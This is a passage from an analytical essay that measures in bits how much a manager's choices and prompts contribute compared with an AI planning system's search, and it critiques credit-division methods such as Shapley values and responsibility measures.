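Explaining a judgment takes much longer than making one. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to judge each item and another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. Marking specific passages can be a faster way to give reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people spent 419 seconds choosing between two long answers, and 455 seconds if they also marked passages in both. The marks increased the average number of training pairs from 1 to 10.4 for only 9 percent more time, though the pairs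 overlap in content and so probably don't contain ten times as much information.

The extra feedback took little extra time because people had already read both answers carefully. The same would be true of Habryka's ten-hour evaluations. Someone who has spent 80 hours studying eight plans could probably rank them all in a few more minutes, which would raise the maximum they could supply from 3 bits to 15.3.

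## Counting the prompt, the constraints and the objective

The cap of 3 bits leaves out the instructions the manager gave the system before it produced the eight timetables. We can count the bits in an instruction in at least three ways, which can give very different totals for the same instruction.

### Three ways to count an instruction

Suppose the manager types "Please give every driver Sunday off." One way to measure this prompt is to count the bits needed to store it after compression. It has 36 characters, so at the 1 bit per character assumed earlier for fluent English, it takes about 36 bits.

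We could also measure the request by how unusual it is. If one manager in four asks for free Sundays, learning that this manager asked gives a colleague log2 4, or 2 bits, of information. A code designed for managers' requests would also need only 2 bits to store it. A general-purpose code needs 36 bits because it has to allow for everything else a person might write, and because it preserves the exact wording, including "please".

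We could instead measure how much the instruction changes the output. Suppose one in eight of the system's proposed timetables gives free Sundays if nobody asks for them, and all of them do if the manager asks. The request makes each such timetable eight times as likely, so it shares 3 bits of information with the output.

The table shows the results of all three methods for this sentence and two others. The calculations assume that one manager in 16 asks for last week's timetable and one in a million asks for purple print. They also assume that, without instructions, the system would produce each of 2^60 good timetables, including last week's, equally often.

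| Instruction | Compressed length (bits) | Improbability among requests (bits) | Shared with the timetable (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Please give every driver Sunday off." | 36 | 2 | 3 |
| "Use last week's timetable." | 26 | 4 | 60 |
| "Print the timetable in purple." | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Compressed length is too high when the wording doesn't affect the result. It can also be far too low, because a few words can refer to a lot of information stored elsewhere. For example, "Use last week's timetable" determines every stop of every van.

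A request's improbability doesn't depend on its wording if we count all the ways of making that request together. However, improbability doesn't measure how much a request changes the result, since an unusual request, like the one for purple print, can be trivial and a common one can change the whole timetable.

Shared information measures the request's effect on the output, but it depends on what the system would have done anyway. If the system already gave everyone Sunday off, a request for Sundays off would share no information with the timetable. The measure also doesn't show whether the effect is good. A mistaken request for the longest routes can share as many bits with the timetable as a request for the shortest.

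We can count constraints in the same way. A rule that the chemist must get its delivery before nine supplies 5 bits if one proposal in 32 would have met it anyway. The bits from several rules add up only if the rules are unrelated. A second rule that the bakery next door must also get its delivery before nine may supply 5 bits by itself, but a van that reaches one shop in time will usually reach the other. If one proposal in 40 would have met both rules anyway, together they supply 5.3 bits instead of 10.

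Constraints can also reduce how much the system can improve the objective. Suppose that one in 32 random timetables meets the chemist's rule, and that the rule is unrelated to driving time. If the system can find timetables as rare as one in 2^40, it uses 5 of those 40 bits to satisfy the rule and has 35 left for driving time.

### Short prompts and delegated decisions

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) counts choices instead of bits. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story requires about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, which he admits is an oversimplification. A program that writes the story from the prompt has to make the other 99 percent.

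If we assume six characters per word, including the space, and 1 bit per character, the story takes about 60,000 bits and the prompt about 600. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but 600 bits is 15 times the 40 search bits credited to the planning system. If the length of an instruction measured optimization, the manager could supply more of it than the system by typing a long paragraph.

Chiang's count also gives every choice equal weight. Changing "a" to "the" and making the narrator the murderer could each take one word, but the second affects thousands of later words. A hundred-word prompt may therefore settle much more than 1 percent of what matters to a reader.

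In a passage quoted in *A.I. and Art*, Chiang imagines a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a different hundred thousand words of fiction. He thinks its user might deserve to be called the author. But he doubts that companies want to build such a program, because the appeal of their products is that they generate far more than the user puts in.

Kreminski (2025), in *Endless Forms Most Similar*, calls the result of very short prompts the "dearth of the author". A person who writes 1,500 words makes at least 1,500 decisions, or slightly fewer if grammar dictates some of the words, and usually many more counting decisions about characters, evidence or plot. In the past, writers couldn't make a text longer without deciding which words to add. With an AI tool they can, so each word may reflect much less of what they wanted to express.

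Kreminski explains why the results look alike by describing the model, the prompt and the random seed (a number that determines the program's random choices) as strings of bits. If two people use the same model, only the prompt and the seed can differ, and everything else in the output has to come from the model. Two people who both ask for a story about a cat pirate are therefore likely to get similar characters and plots.

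The seed adds variety, but the user doesn't choose it. Kreminski warns that using more randomness to increase variety may reduce the user's control. Choosing among the outputs gives some of that control back. If a user generates eight pictures from eight seeds and keeps one, their choice supplies up to 3 bits that would otherwise have been left to chance. A viewer can't tell from the final picture how many attempts the user made.

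Kreminski would prefer tools to ask more questions. For example, a tool could ask which breed of cat the user wants, or whether the pirates are violent oppressors of mice or cuddly residents of a tropical island. If a question has four equally likely answers, the user supplies 2 bits by answering it, before the tool generates anything.

### Calculating what the prompt and output share

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* uses a language model's own probabilities to calculate shared information. The model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Let p(y) be the probability of output y with no prompt, and p(y|x) its probability with prompt x. The human contribution is

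$$\frac{\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}-\log_2\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)}}{\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}}.$$

For example, if a paragraph takes 600 bits to specify without the prompt and 500 bits with it, the prompt shares 100 bits with the paragraph. The human contribution is then 100 of the 600 bits, or about 17 percent.

The researchers tested the measure using news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They asked language models either to polish the original text or to write a new one from a summary or a title. For everything except the poems, they also had the models write from a subject of a few words. The measured contribution fell as the models received less information. In two examples from real conversations with ChatGPT, it was 92.86 percent for an editing request and 16.14 percent for a creative writing request.

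Three annotators also judged which of two examples contained more human contribution. Their majority verdict agreed with the human-contribution measure for 95.93 percent of 1,500 pairs. The researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the closest cases. They also told the annotators to judge contribution by the ratio of human-provided information to total information. The result therefore shows that people can roughly estimate what the formula calculates, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have defined contribution that way themselves.

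The percentage depends on the length of the output. When the researchers used the same titles to generate longer texts, the measured contribution fell. If the user in the example above asks for a second paragraph that takes 600 bits to specify with or without the prompt, the contribution falls from 17 to 8 percent, although the prompt still shares 100 bits with the text. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, also lowers the percentage.

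The researchers point out that someone can score nearly 100 percent on their measure with any text, good or bad, by typing it in and asking the model to repeat it. They caution that the score doesn't measure creativity, and that selecting and editing outputs may be a significant creative contribution.

The formula doesn't count selection. A user who reads eight paragraphs and keeps the best gets credit only for the prompt. Counting the choice would add at most 3 bits, which is 0.5% of a 600-bit paragraph, even if the other seven were useless.

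The result also depends on using the model's unprompted output as the baseline. Suppose the baseline is instead the average output across all managers' requests. A quarter of managers ask for free Sundays and always get them, and the rest get them one time in eight, so 34 percent of all timetables have free Sundays. Asking for free Sundays then makes them only 2.9 times as likely as in the baseline, which is 1.5 bits instead of 3. With this baseline, an instruction cannot share more bits with the output than its own improbability among requests, which is 2 bits here, whereas with the unprompted baseline it can share many more, as the request for last week's timetable does.

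### Gwern's tally for one picture

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern counts a total of under 65 bits for a picture of a staring eye in a jar. He made it with Midjourney to accompany the line "The Great Work goes on" on his website's error page. The table shows how he reaches that total.

| Input | Method | Limit (bits) |
|---|---|---:|
| Ratings that taught Midjourney his tastes | log2 of 9,000 ratings | 13 |
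| Style reference | Chosen from fewer than 1,000 | 9 |
| Text prompt | 40 characters at 0.5 bits each | 20 |
| Picks | Up to 10 rounds of choosing from four | 20 |
| Erasing part of the picture to regenerate it | One-ninth of the area | 2.1 |
| Type of enlargement | One of two | 1 |

Some of the logarithms are slightly off. Choosing from 1,000 style references can take 9.97 bits, and choosing one of nine equal areas takes 3.17. Correcting these and the rounding of the first entry raises the total only slightly, to about 67 bits.

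The entry for ratings has a much larger problem. Gwern's figure is log2 of 9,000, or about 13 bits, which is the information in choosing one thing from 9,000, such as a favourite picture. But he gave 9,000 separate ratings, and if each had two possible answers, the limit would be 9,000 bits, almost 700 times his figure. He calls all his numbers upper bounds because his choices were probably predictable, but 13 bits is not an upper bound on what 9,000 ratings can convey.

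The ratings probably contain far fewer than 9,000 bits about his tastes, because many repeat the same information. Suppose his taste were a single number, such as how much he likes bright colours. The error in estimating it from n ratings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of values that can be told apart grows in proportion to √n, and the information grows as half of log2 n. For 9,000 ratings, that is roughly 6.6 bits. Two unrelated tastes would give about 13 bits, which happens to match Gwern's entry, but a hundred would give about 660.

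Even that figure would measure what Midjourney learned about Gwern, not how much the ratings contributed to this picture. The same ratings influence every picture he makes with his personal settings, and they may matter little for a picture of an eye in a jar. He could test this by running the same prompt many times with and without those settings. If the settings made pictures like this one eight times as likely, the ratings would have supplied 3 bits, however many there were.

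Picking can supply 20 bits only if each round builds on the previous one, for example by showing four variations of the last picture Gwern chose. If he generated ten unrelated sets of four and kept the best of all 40 pictures, picking would supply at most log2 40, or 5.3 bits. He describes making variations of reasonable samples for another illustration, so he probably did some of both.

The prompt may also count for less than 20 bits. Gwern leaves the choice of the quotation out of his tally, but the quotation takes up 22 of the prompt's roughly 40 characters. For someone who already knew the quotation, the rest of the prompt would supply about 9 bits at his rate of half a bit per character. He guessed that rate from how predictable image prompts are. At the 1 bit per character assumed earlier, the full prompt would supply about 40 bits.

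Gwern considers about 25 of the bits wasted, because many of the pictures he rejected or edited were malformed or missed the point. A better image generator would reduce the total by those 25 bits, yet the finished picture would match his wishes just as well. The total is therefore a poor measure of how far a picture reflects its maker's intentions, unless we separate the bits that express those intentions from the bits that correct the generator's mistakes.

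### Revising the prompt

People often revise a prompt after seeing what it produces. In data collected by the economist Sijie Lin, a typical sequence goes from "Cat" to "Cat, blue shirt", then "Cat, green shirt", and finally "Cat, green shirt, drink soda". *Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) estimates how much such revisions help by modeling Midjourney users as searching for a good prompt. In the model, users try the prompt that looks most promising, judge the picture, and change their expectations about similar prompts.

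Lin then simulates users who have to commit to an ordered list of prompts before seeing any results. They need 313 percent more prompts to reach the same final prompt, or 284 percent more under a different assumption about which prompts users consider.

An increase of 313 percent means 4.13 times as many prompts. If we use the earlier rule that Q random tries supply about log2 Q bits, adapting the prompts supplies 2.05 bits. The lower estimate gives 1.94 bits.

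This conversion is approximate, because the simulated users don't try prompts at random. They also have to reach the exact prompt that a real user ended with, even though another prompt might have given an equally good picture. The estimates cover only landscapes and assume that each user considers about 22 prompts. Choosing one of 22 takes only about 4.5 bits, so the calculation leaves out most of what the user decided earlier, such as wanting a landscape at all.

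Lin also studies a Midjourney upgrade by running old prompts on the new version and new prompts on the old one. Changes in the prompts account for 73 percent of the shift in the pictures, changes in the software for 20 percent, and the combination of the two for the remaining 7 percent. But the old and new prompts come from separate sessions and are matched by similarity, so some of the 73 percent may reflect people wanting different pictures rather than adapting to the new version.

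### How 10 bits can direct a 40-bit search

A few bits can have a much larger effect if they specify what a powerful search should look for. Suppose the planning system can use any of 1,024 scoring rules, such as driving time, fuel use or how many drivers get home for dinner. Suppose also that the rules' scores are unrelated across random timetables, and that the manager cares about only one rule. Specifying that rule takes log2 1,024, or 10 bits.

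If the manager says nothing and the system picks a rule at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right one. With the right rule, the timetable averages 41.44 bits by the manager's ordering. With any other rule, it is no better for the manager than a random timetable, which averages 1.44 bits. The overall average is 1.48 bits. Naming the right rule takes 10 bits of instruction and raises the average to 41.44 bits, a gain of almost 40.

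Most of the gain comes from the last few bits, as the next table shows.

| Bits of instruction | Rules still possible | Average bits by the manager's ordering |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 41.4 |

The tenth bit adds 20 bits to the average, as much as the first nine combined. The system couldn't avoid this by compromising between the last two rules. Only one timetable in 2^40 is in the top 2^-20 by both of two unrelated rules, and such a timetable would average the same 21.4 bits for the manager.

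This doesn't break the cap on selection, because naming a rule, like giving a ranking, amounts to choosing among timetables the manager hasn't seen. Without the manager, the system would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of proposing a timetable found with the right rule. The manager makes that certain, which is a gain of 10 bits over what the system would otherwise have proposed. The gain of almost 40 bits is measured relative to random timetables.

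The manager needs to name the right rule or one very close to it. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, even a rule with a 0.9 correlation with what the manager wants would yield only about 33 bits instead of 40.

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, raised a more general version of this issue in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He conjectured that observing n bits lets a system perform at most n additional bits of optimization. In a simple case that fits the conjecture, a lamp turns on only if someone sets a switch to match a hidden coin. A person who can't see the coin has no control over the lamp, because it will be on half the time whatever they do. A person who sees the coin can turn the lamp on or off at will, so one observed bit gives one bit of control.

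Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender includes the correct 50-bit password. A sender who guesses the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who knows it can send the full million. This led him to suggest that each observed bit might at most roughly double the optimization. The lamp example shows that this can't be the whole rule, since doubling zero gives zero. The tenth bit of the manager's instruction has a similar effect, because it doubles the chance that the system is using the right scoring rule.

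As dr s argued in response, such large gains are possible only if the world is already set up to allow them. A password gives access to a bank account because somebody built the bank's computer system and put money in the account. Similarly, the manager's 10 bits can direct a 40-bit search only because somebody built the planning system and wrote its scoring rules.

Wentworth's definition of optimization, unlike Yudkowsky's, measures how much an observer could learn from the outcome about a goal assigned to someone at random. By this definition, the search gives the manager no extra bits. An observer who studies the timetable can learn at most which of the 1,024 rules the manager named, which is 10 bits. The manager gets 40 bits only on Yudkowsky's scale. Likewise, the sender in the password example still has to compose the million-bit message. A person can get an extremely rare result with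 a short instruction, but they can choose among only as many kinds of result as there are instructions they could give.

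## What comparing the two figures shows

The comparison of 3 bits with 40 leaves out whatever the manager contributed through instructions. Even as a comparison of the search with the choice alone, it supports less than it seems to. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Only one random timetable in 2^40 would do as well as the AI system's proposals, so the search supplied 40 bits.
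2. The manager chose one of eight proposals, so the choice supplied at most 3 bits.
3. The 40 and the 3 are amounts of the same quantity.
4. Each party's share of the optimizing is its share of that quantity.

The conclusion is that the AI system did at least 40/43, or 93 percent, of the optimizing.

Premises 1 and 2 are true given the definitions. The 40-bit figure compares the proposals with random timetables by driving time. It would be 10 bits if we compared them with a dispatcher's drafts instead. The 3-bit figure compares the manager's results with the system's own proposals, by whatever ordering the manager uses. The two figures have different baselines and may use different orderings, so Premise 3 needs an argument.

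### When the figures add

Some questions about shares have clear answers. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer this because separate laws give the two forces in the same units.

Bits add in a similar way if we fix a target. Let A be a set of timetables, and let R(A), Q(A) and P(A) be the probabilities that a random timetable, a single proposal and the manager's final choice fall in A. Then

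$$\log_2\frac{P(A)}{R(A)}=\log_2\frac{Q(A)}{R(A)}+\log_2\frac{P(A)}{Q(A)}.$$

The first term on the right is how much the search contributes to hitting the target, and the second is how much the person's choice contributes, which is at most log2 k.

Suppose the manager also wants short driving times, and the proposals are random draws from the top 2^-40 of timetables. If the target is the top 2^-43, one proposal in eight hits it, so the search contributes exactly 40 bits. The best of eight hits it 66 percent of the time, so the choice contributes another 2.4 bits. Using average scores instead of a fixed target gives 2.48 bits for the choice, as before, and the cap is 3. Premise 3 holds in this case, and the AI system's share is about 94 percent.

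However, this is also the case where the manager matters least, because the system could have picked the shortest timetable itself.

### How a choice among eight can gain 8 bits

If the manager's valuation has a correlation of only 0.5 with the system's score, a typical proposal has about 12 bits of optimization by that valuation instead of 40. The manager values it 3.52 standard deviations above the average random timetable, and the values of individual proposals vary around that point with a standard deviation of 0.87.

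The best of eight independent draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 0.87, so the manager's pick averages 3.52 + 1.42 × 0.87, or about 4.76. Only about one random timetable in a million is that good, which corresponds to 20 bits. The choice therefore gains nearly 8 bits, although the cap for eight options is 3 bits.

The next table shows why this is possible. It measures the same two timetables against both baselines.

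| Timetable, by the manager's ordering | Random timetables at least as good | Proposals at least as good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical proposal | 1 in 4,700 (12.2 bits) | 1 in 2 (1.0 bits) |
| Typical best of eight | 1 in 1 million (20.0 bits) | 1 in 13 (3.7 bits) |
| Gain from choosing | 7.8 bits | 2.7 bits |

Moving from the first row to the second makes a timetable about 216 times rarer among random timetables, but only 6.5 times rarer among the proposals. Good timetables are far out in the tail of the random distribution, where a small improvement makes them much rarer. Among the proposals, the same improvement is only a small move from the middle of the distribution.

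The cap applies to the gain measured against the proposals, and 2.7 bits is within it. The cap also holds for any fixed target. For example, a single proposal has a 7.7 percent chance of being among the manager's top one in a million, and choosing from eight raises that to 47 percent. That is a 6.1-fold increase, which is below the eightfold limit. No theorem limits the gain measured against random timetables.

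These figures are average positions converted into bits. Converting each timetable's position into bits before averaging gives a gain of about 7.5 bits, so the method makes little difference. The correlation between the two orderings matters more. By the same calculation, the choice gains 2.7 bits if the orderings are unrelated, about 6 at a correlation of 0.3, about 8 at 0.7 and about 6 again at 0.9. When the orderings agree closely, the proposals are all about equally good by the manager's ordering, so choosing among them gains less.

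If the target is fixed at the manager's top one in a million, we can still add the contributions: 16.3 bits from the search and 2.6 from the choice. If we instead measure how far each party moved the typical result up the manager's ranking, the search contributes 11.2 bits (from 1 bit for a typical random timetable to 12.2) and the choice 7.8. Both pairs are correct, and both differ from the figures of 40 and 3 bits.

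### Replacing the manager or the AI system

A more practical way to compare the two is to replace each in turn and see how much worse the result becomes. We can replace the manager with a random pick from the menu, or replace the AI system's proposals with eight random timetables. With the correlation at 0.5, the typical results by the manager's ordering are:

| Options | Random pick | Manager's pick |
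|---|---:|---:|
| Eight random timetables | 1.0 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Eight AI proposals | 12.2 bits | 20.0 bits |

Replacing the manager loses 7.8 bits, and replacing the AI system's proposals loses 16.3, so the AI system matters only about twice as much by this test. The two losses add up to 24.1 bits, but replacing both parties loses only 19. We can't treat the losses as shares of a total, because about 5 bits depend on having both the manager and the AI system, and each test counts those bits in full.

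We could avoid the double counting by starting with random timetables and a random pick, then adding one party at a time. If we add the AI system first, it gets 11.2 bits and the manager gets 7.8. If we add the manager first, the manager gets 2.7 and the AI system gets 16.3. Adding the manager first instead of second therefore lowers the manager's share from 41 percent to 14 percent.

Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, concludes that we can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if they act independently. In his example, if two people lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one person lays all the bricks and the other only prepares mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar would be meaningless.

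When the manager and the system rank timetables the same way, their contributions can be counted separately and in either order. Choosing the best of eight adds 2.48 bits on average, whether the options are random timetables or the system's proposals. When their rankings only partly agree, the value of choosing depends on what the search has already done. No single amount can then be credited to each party, so Premise 4 fails.

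Whether the manager and the AI increase or reduce each other's contributions also depends on the units. The manager's choice adds more bits with the AI proposals than with random timetables (7.8 compared with 2.7), but slightly less value when measured in standard deviations of the manager's valuation (1.23 compared with 1.42). If the manager values timetables by money saved, and savings follow the bell curve, the choice saves less money with the AI proposals than with random timetables.

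Lewontin also criticizes the usual workaround, which is to divide up the variation in results instead of the results themselves. Suppose a thousand firms use the same planning system on the same routes, with menus of the same quality. Any consistent differences between their results come from their managers, so an analysis of variation would attribute all of those differences to the managers, even though every firm would lose most of its gains if the system broke down.

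Replacement tests can miss a contribution entirely if someone else would have made it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All of them overfish, so a test that replaces one fisherman at a time would show no effect from any of them, although together they destroyed the fishery. Similarly, if two managers with the same tastes both review the menu, replacing either of them may change nothing.

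### Dividing the credit with a Shapley average

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, deals with the order problem by averaging over all possible orders. This gives the manager about 5 bits (the average of 2.7 and 7.8) and the AI system about 14 (the average of 11.2 and 16.3), so the manager's share is 28 percent.

This rule has a strong mathematical justification. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties that together allow no other rule:

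- The shares add up to the whole gain over the baseline.
- A party that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Two parties that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- If we add two measures of the result together, each party's shares add too.

For anyone who accepts these properties, a Shapley average therefore settles how to treat the order of removal, but not which result to measure. If we replace bits with the probability of getting one of the manager's top one-in-a-million timetables, a random pick from the AI system's proposals succeeds 7.7 percent of the time, the manager choosing among random timetables almost never succeeds, and the two together succeed 47 percent of the time. The manager's Shapley share rises from 28 percent to 42 percent, although the people, the program and the timetables are the same.

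The shares also depend on how we count the parties. If we treat the search program and its road map as two contributors, each useless without the other, there are six possible orders instead of two. The manager comes last in a third of them instead of half, so the manager's average falls to 4.4 bits and their share to 23 percent, even though their choice hasn't changed.

We might object to averaging over both orders because the AI system always acts first. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) adapts the method to use such causal knowledge. Counting only the order in which the AI system acts first makes the manager's share 41 percent, but acting later doesn't seem a good reason to give the manager more credit.

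An equal split can also be uninformative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that if a result has value only when every contributor is present, the Shapley value divides the credit equally. If a safe needs two keys, each keyholder gets half the credit, even if one spent a year obtaining a key and the other found one on the pavement.

The number can also be hard to interpret. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" and questions why we should expect importance to add up when contributors interact. For the delivery firm, the four results in the replacement table seem more useful than any division of them, because they show what the firm would lose by dismissing the manager or cancelling the software, decisions it might face.

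### Valid conclusions

Choosing among k options can make any fixed kind of result at most k times as likely as it is in a single proposal, which for eight options is the 3-bit cap. If only one proposal in a million suits a driver who uses a wheelchair, even a perfect choice among eight will provide a suitable timetable at most eight times in a million. Training the manager to choose better wouldn't raise that limit, so the firm would have to change the instructions, edit a timetable or request many more proposals.

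Because the search supplied 40 bits, someone who looked at random timetables one at a time would need about 2^40 of them, on average, to find one that met the system's standard. At one per second, without breaks, this would take about 35,000 years, so a manager couldn't replace the search by reading random timetables.

This doesn't mean that the AI system saved the manager 35,000 years. With the correlation at 0.5, a manager inspecting random timetables would need, on average, only about 78 minutes to find one they liked as much as a typical AI proposal, and about 12 days to find one as good as their typical pick from the AI menu. If the dispatcher drafted the timetables instead, the firm would need about a thousand drafts to get one that met the system's standard.

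The figure of 35,000 years also applies only if the person inspecting the timetables learns nothing from one to the next. As with Habryka's rare plans, asking questions that each ruled out half of the possibilities would be far quicker, so the figure doesn't rule out people finding such a timetable by planning.

### Importance

The manager's choice can be important even though it supplies few bits. If seven of the eight timetables would bankrupt the firm and one would save it, the choice supplies at most 3 bits, but the firm's survival depends on it. Conversely, a search that supplies 40 bits may save only a few minutes of driving.

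Part of the difficulty is that "more important" is ambiguous. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines several meanings of calling one cause more important than another, to see whether courts could use such comparisons to divide legal responsibility. For a timetable, the more important contributor might be the one whose absence would do more harm, who would be harder to replace, or who made the result less likely to happen by chance. Only the last is close to what bits measure.

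### Responsibility

Measures of responsibility often depend on whether someone's action was decisive, which has little to do with the number of options. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) compares an election won 11-0 with one won 6-5. In the 6-5 election, each winning vote was decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11-0 election, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote's degree is 1/6.

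Suppose one of the eight timetables keeps a driver at the wheel for too long and the manager picks it. If any of the other seven would have avoided the resulting accident, the manager's choice was decisive, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The degree would be the same if the menu had two timetables or a thousand. The AI system's decision to include that timetable was also decisive, so its degree is 1 as well. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total.

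A Shapley average can be a poor guide to blame, even though it divides a fixed total. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that the method may assign more blame to whoever contributed more to the task, which doesn't fit how people usually think about collaboration. A careless manager shouldn't escape blame because the AI system did most of the work of finding short routes.

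Kaiserman (2017) notes in *Partial Liability* that in tort law, which covers compensation for harm, a defendant is usually either fully liable or not liable at all. He argues that defendants should instead be liable to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Even on that view, the 40 bits wouldn't determine anyone's share of the liability, because finding short routes isn't wrongdoing.

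The bits in this example are also averages or limits across many menus, while blame usually concerns one event. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, distinguish predicting the effects of causes from finding the causes of a past outcome. To judge the manager after the accident, we would need to know what was on that day's menu and what the manager could reasonably have noticed.

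### Control

Douer and Meyer have used information theory to measure how much a person influences the output of an automated system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start with the uncertainty about the final action. They then calculate what fraction remains once we know everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. If Z is the action and Y stands for those automation variables, the human share is

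$$\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)},$$

where H(Z) is the entropy of the action and H(Z | Y) is the average entropy that remains when Y is known.

They apply this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. If the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, and both weigh mistakes the same way, the human share is below 20 percent. With automation three times as good, the share is under 10 percent when the operator and the automation have similar thresholds for firing, but rises to 40 to 50 percent when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. These results come from calculations that assume a rational operator, not from observations of real ones. As in the timetable example, a person's choice has more effect when their preferences differ from the system's.

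Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control, and that an operator may take the legal blame for outcomes they barely influenced. This is a serious warning for a firm that relies on its manager to catch every problem in the proposals. But they base this conclusion on the operator's limited influence on the action, not on a comparison of search bits with selection bits.

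Their measure can move in the opposite direction from such a comparison. Suppose there are 2^100 possible timetables, the system is equally likely to propose any of the 2^60 that meet its standard, and the manager's pick from eight different proposals is unpredictable. The final timetable has 60 bits of entropy, and 3 remain once we know the eight proposals, so the human share is 5 percent. Now suppose a stricter search accepts only the best 1,024 timetables. The search bits rise from 40 to 90, but the final timetable has only 10 bits of entropy, so the human share rises to about 30 percent, even if the manager picks at random.

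A measure of influence therefore isn't a measure of control either, because control also requires the influence to serve what the person wants. The 3-bit cap limits how far a manager can steer towards a rare result by choosing from eight proposals, but not how well they can avoid a bad one. In the earlier example where half of all proposals are unusable, choosing from eight makes an unusable result 128 times less likely. If the manager can also reject all eight and keep last week's timetable, they never have to accept an unusable proposal.
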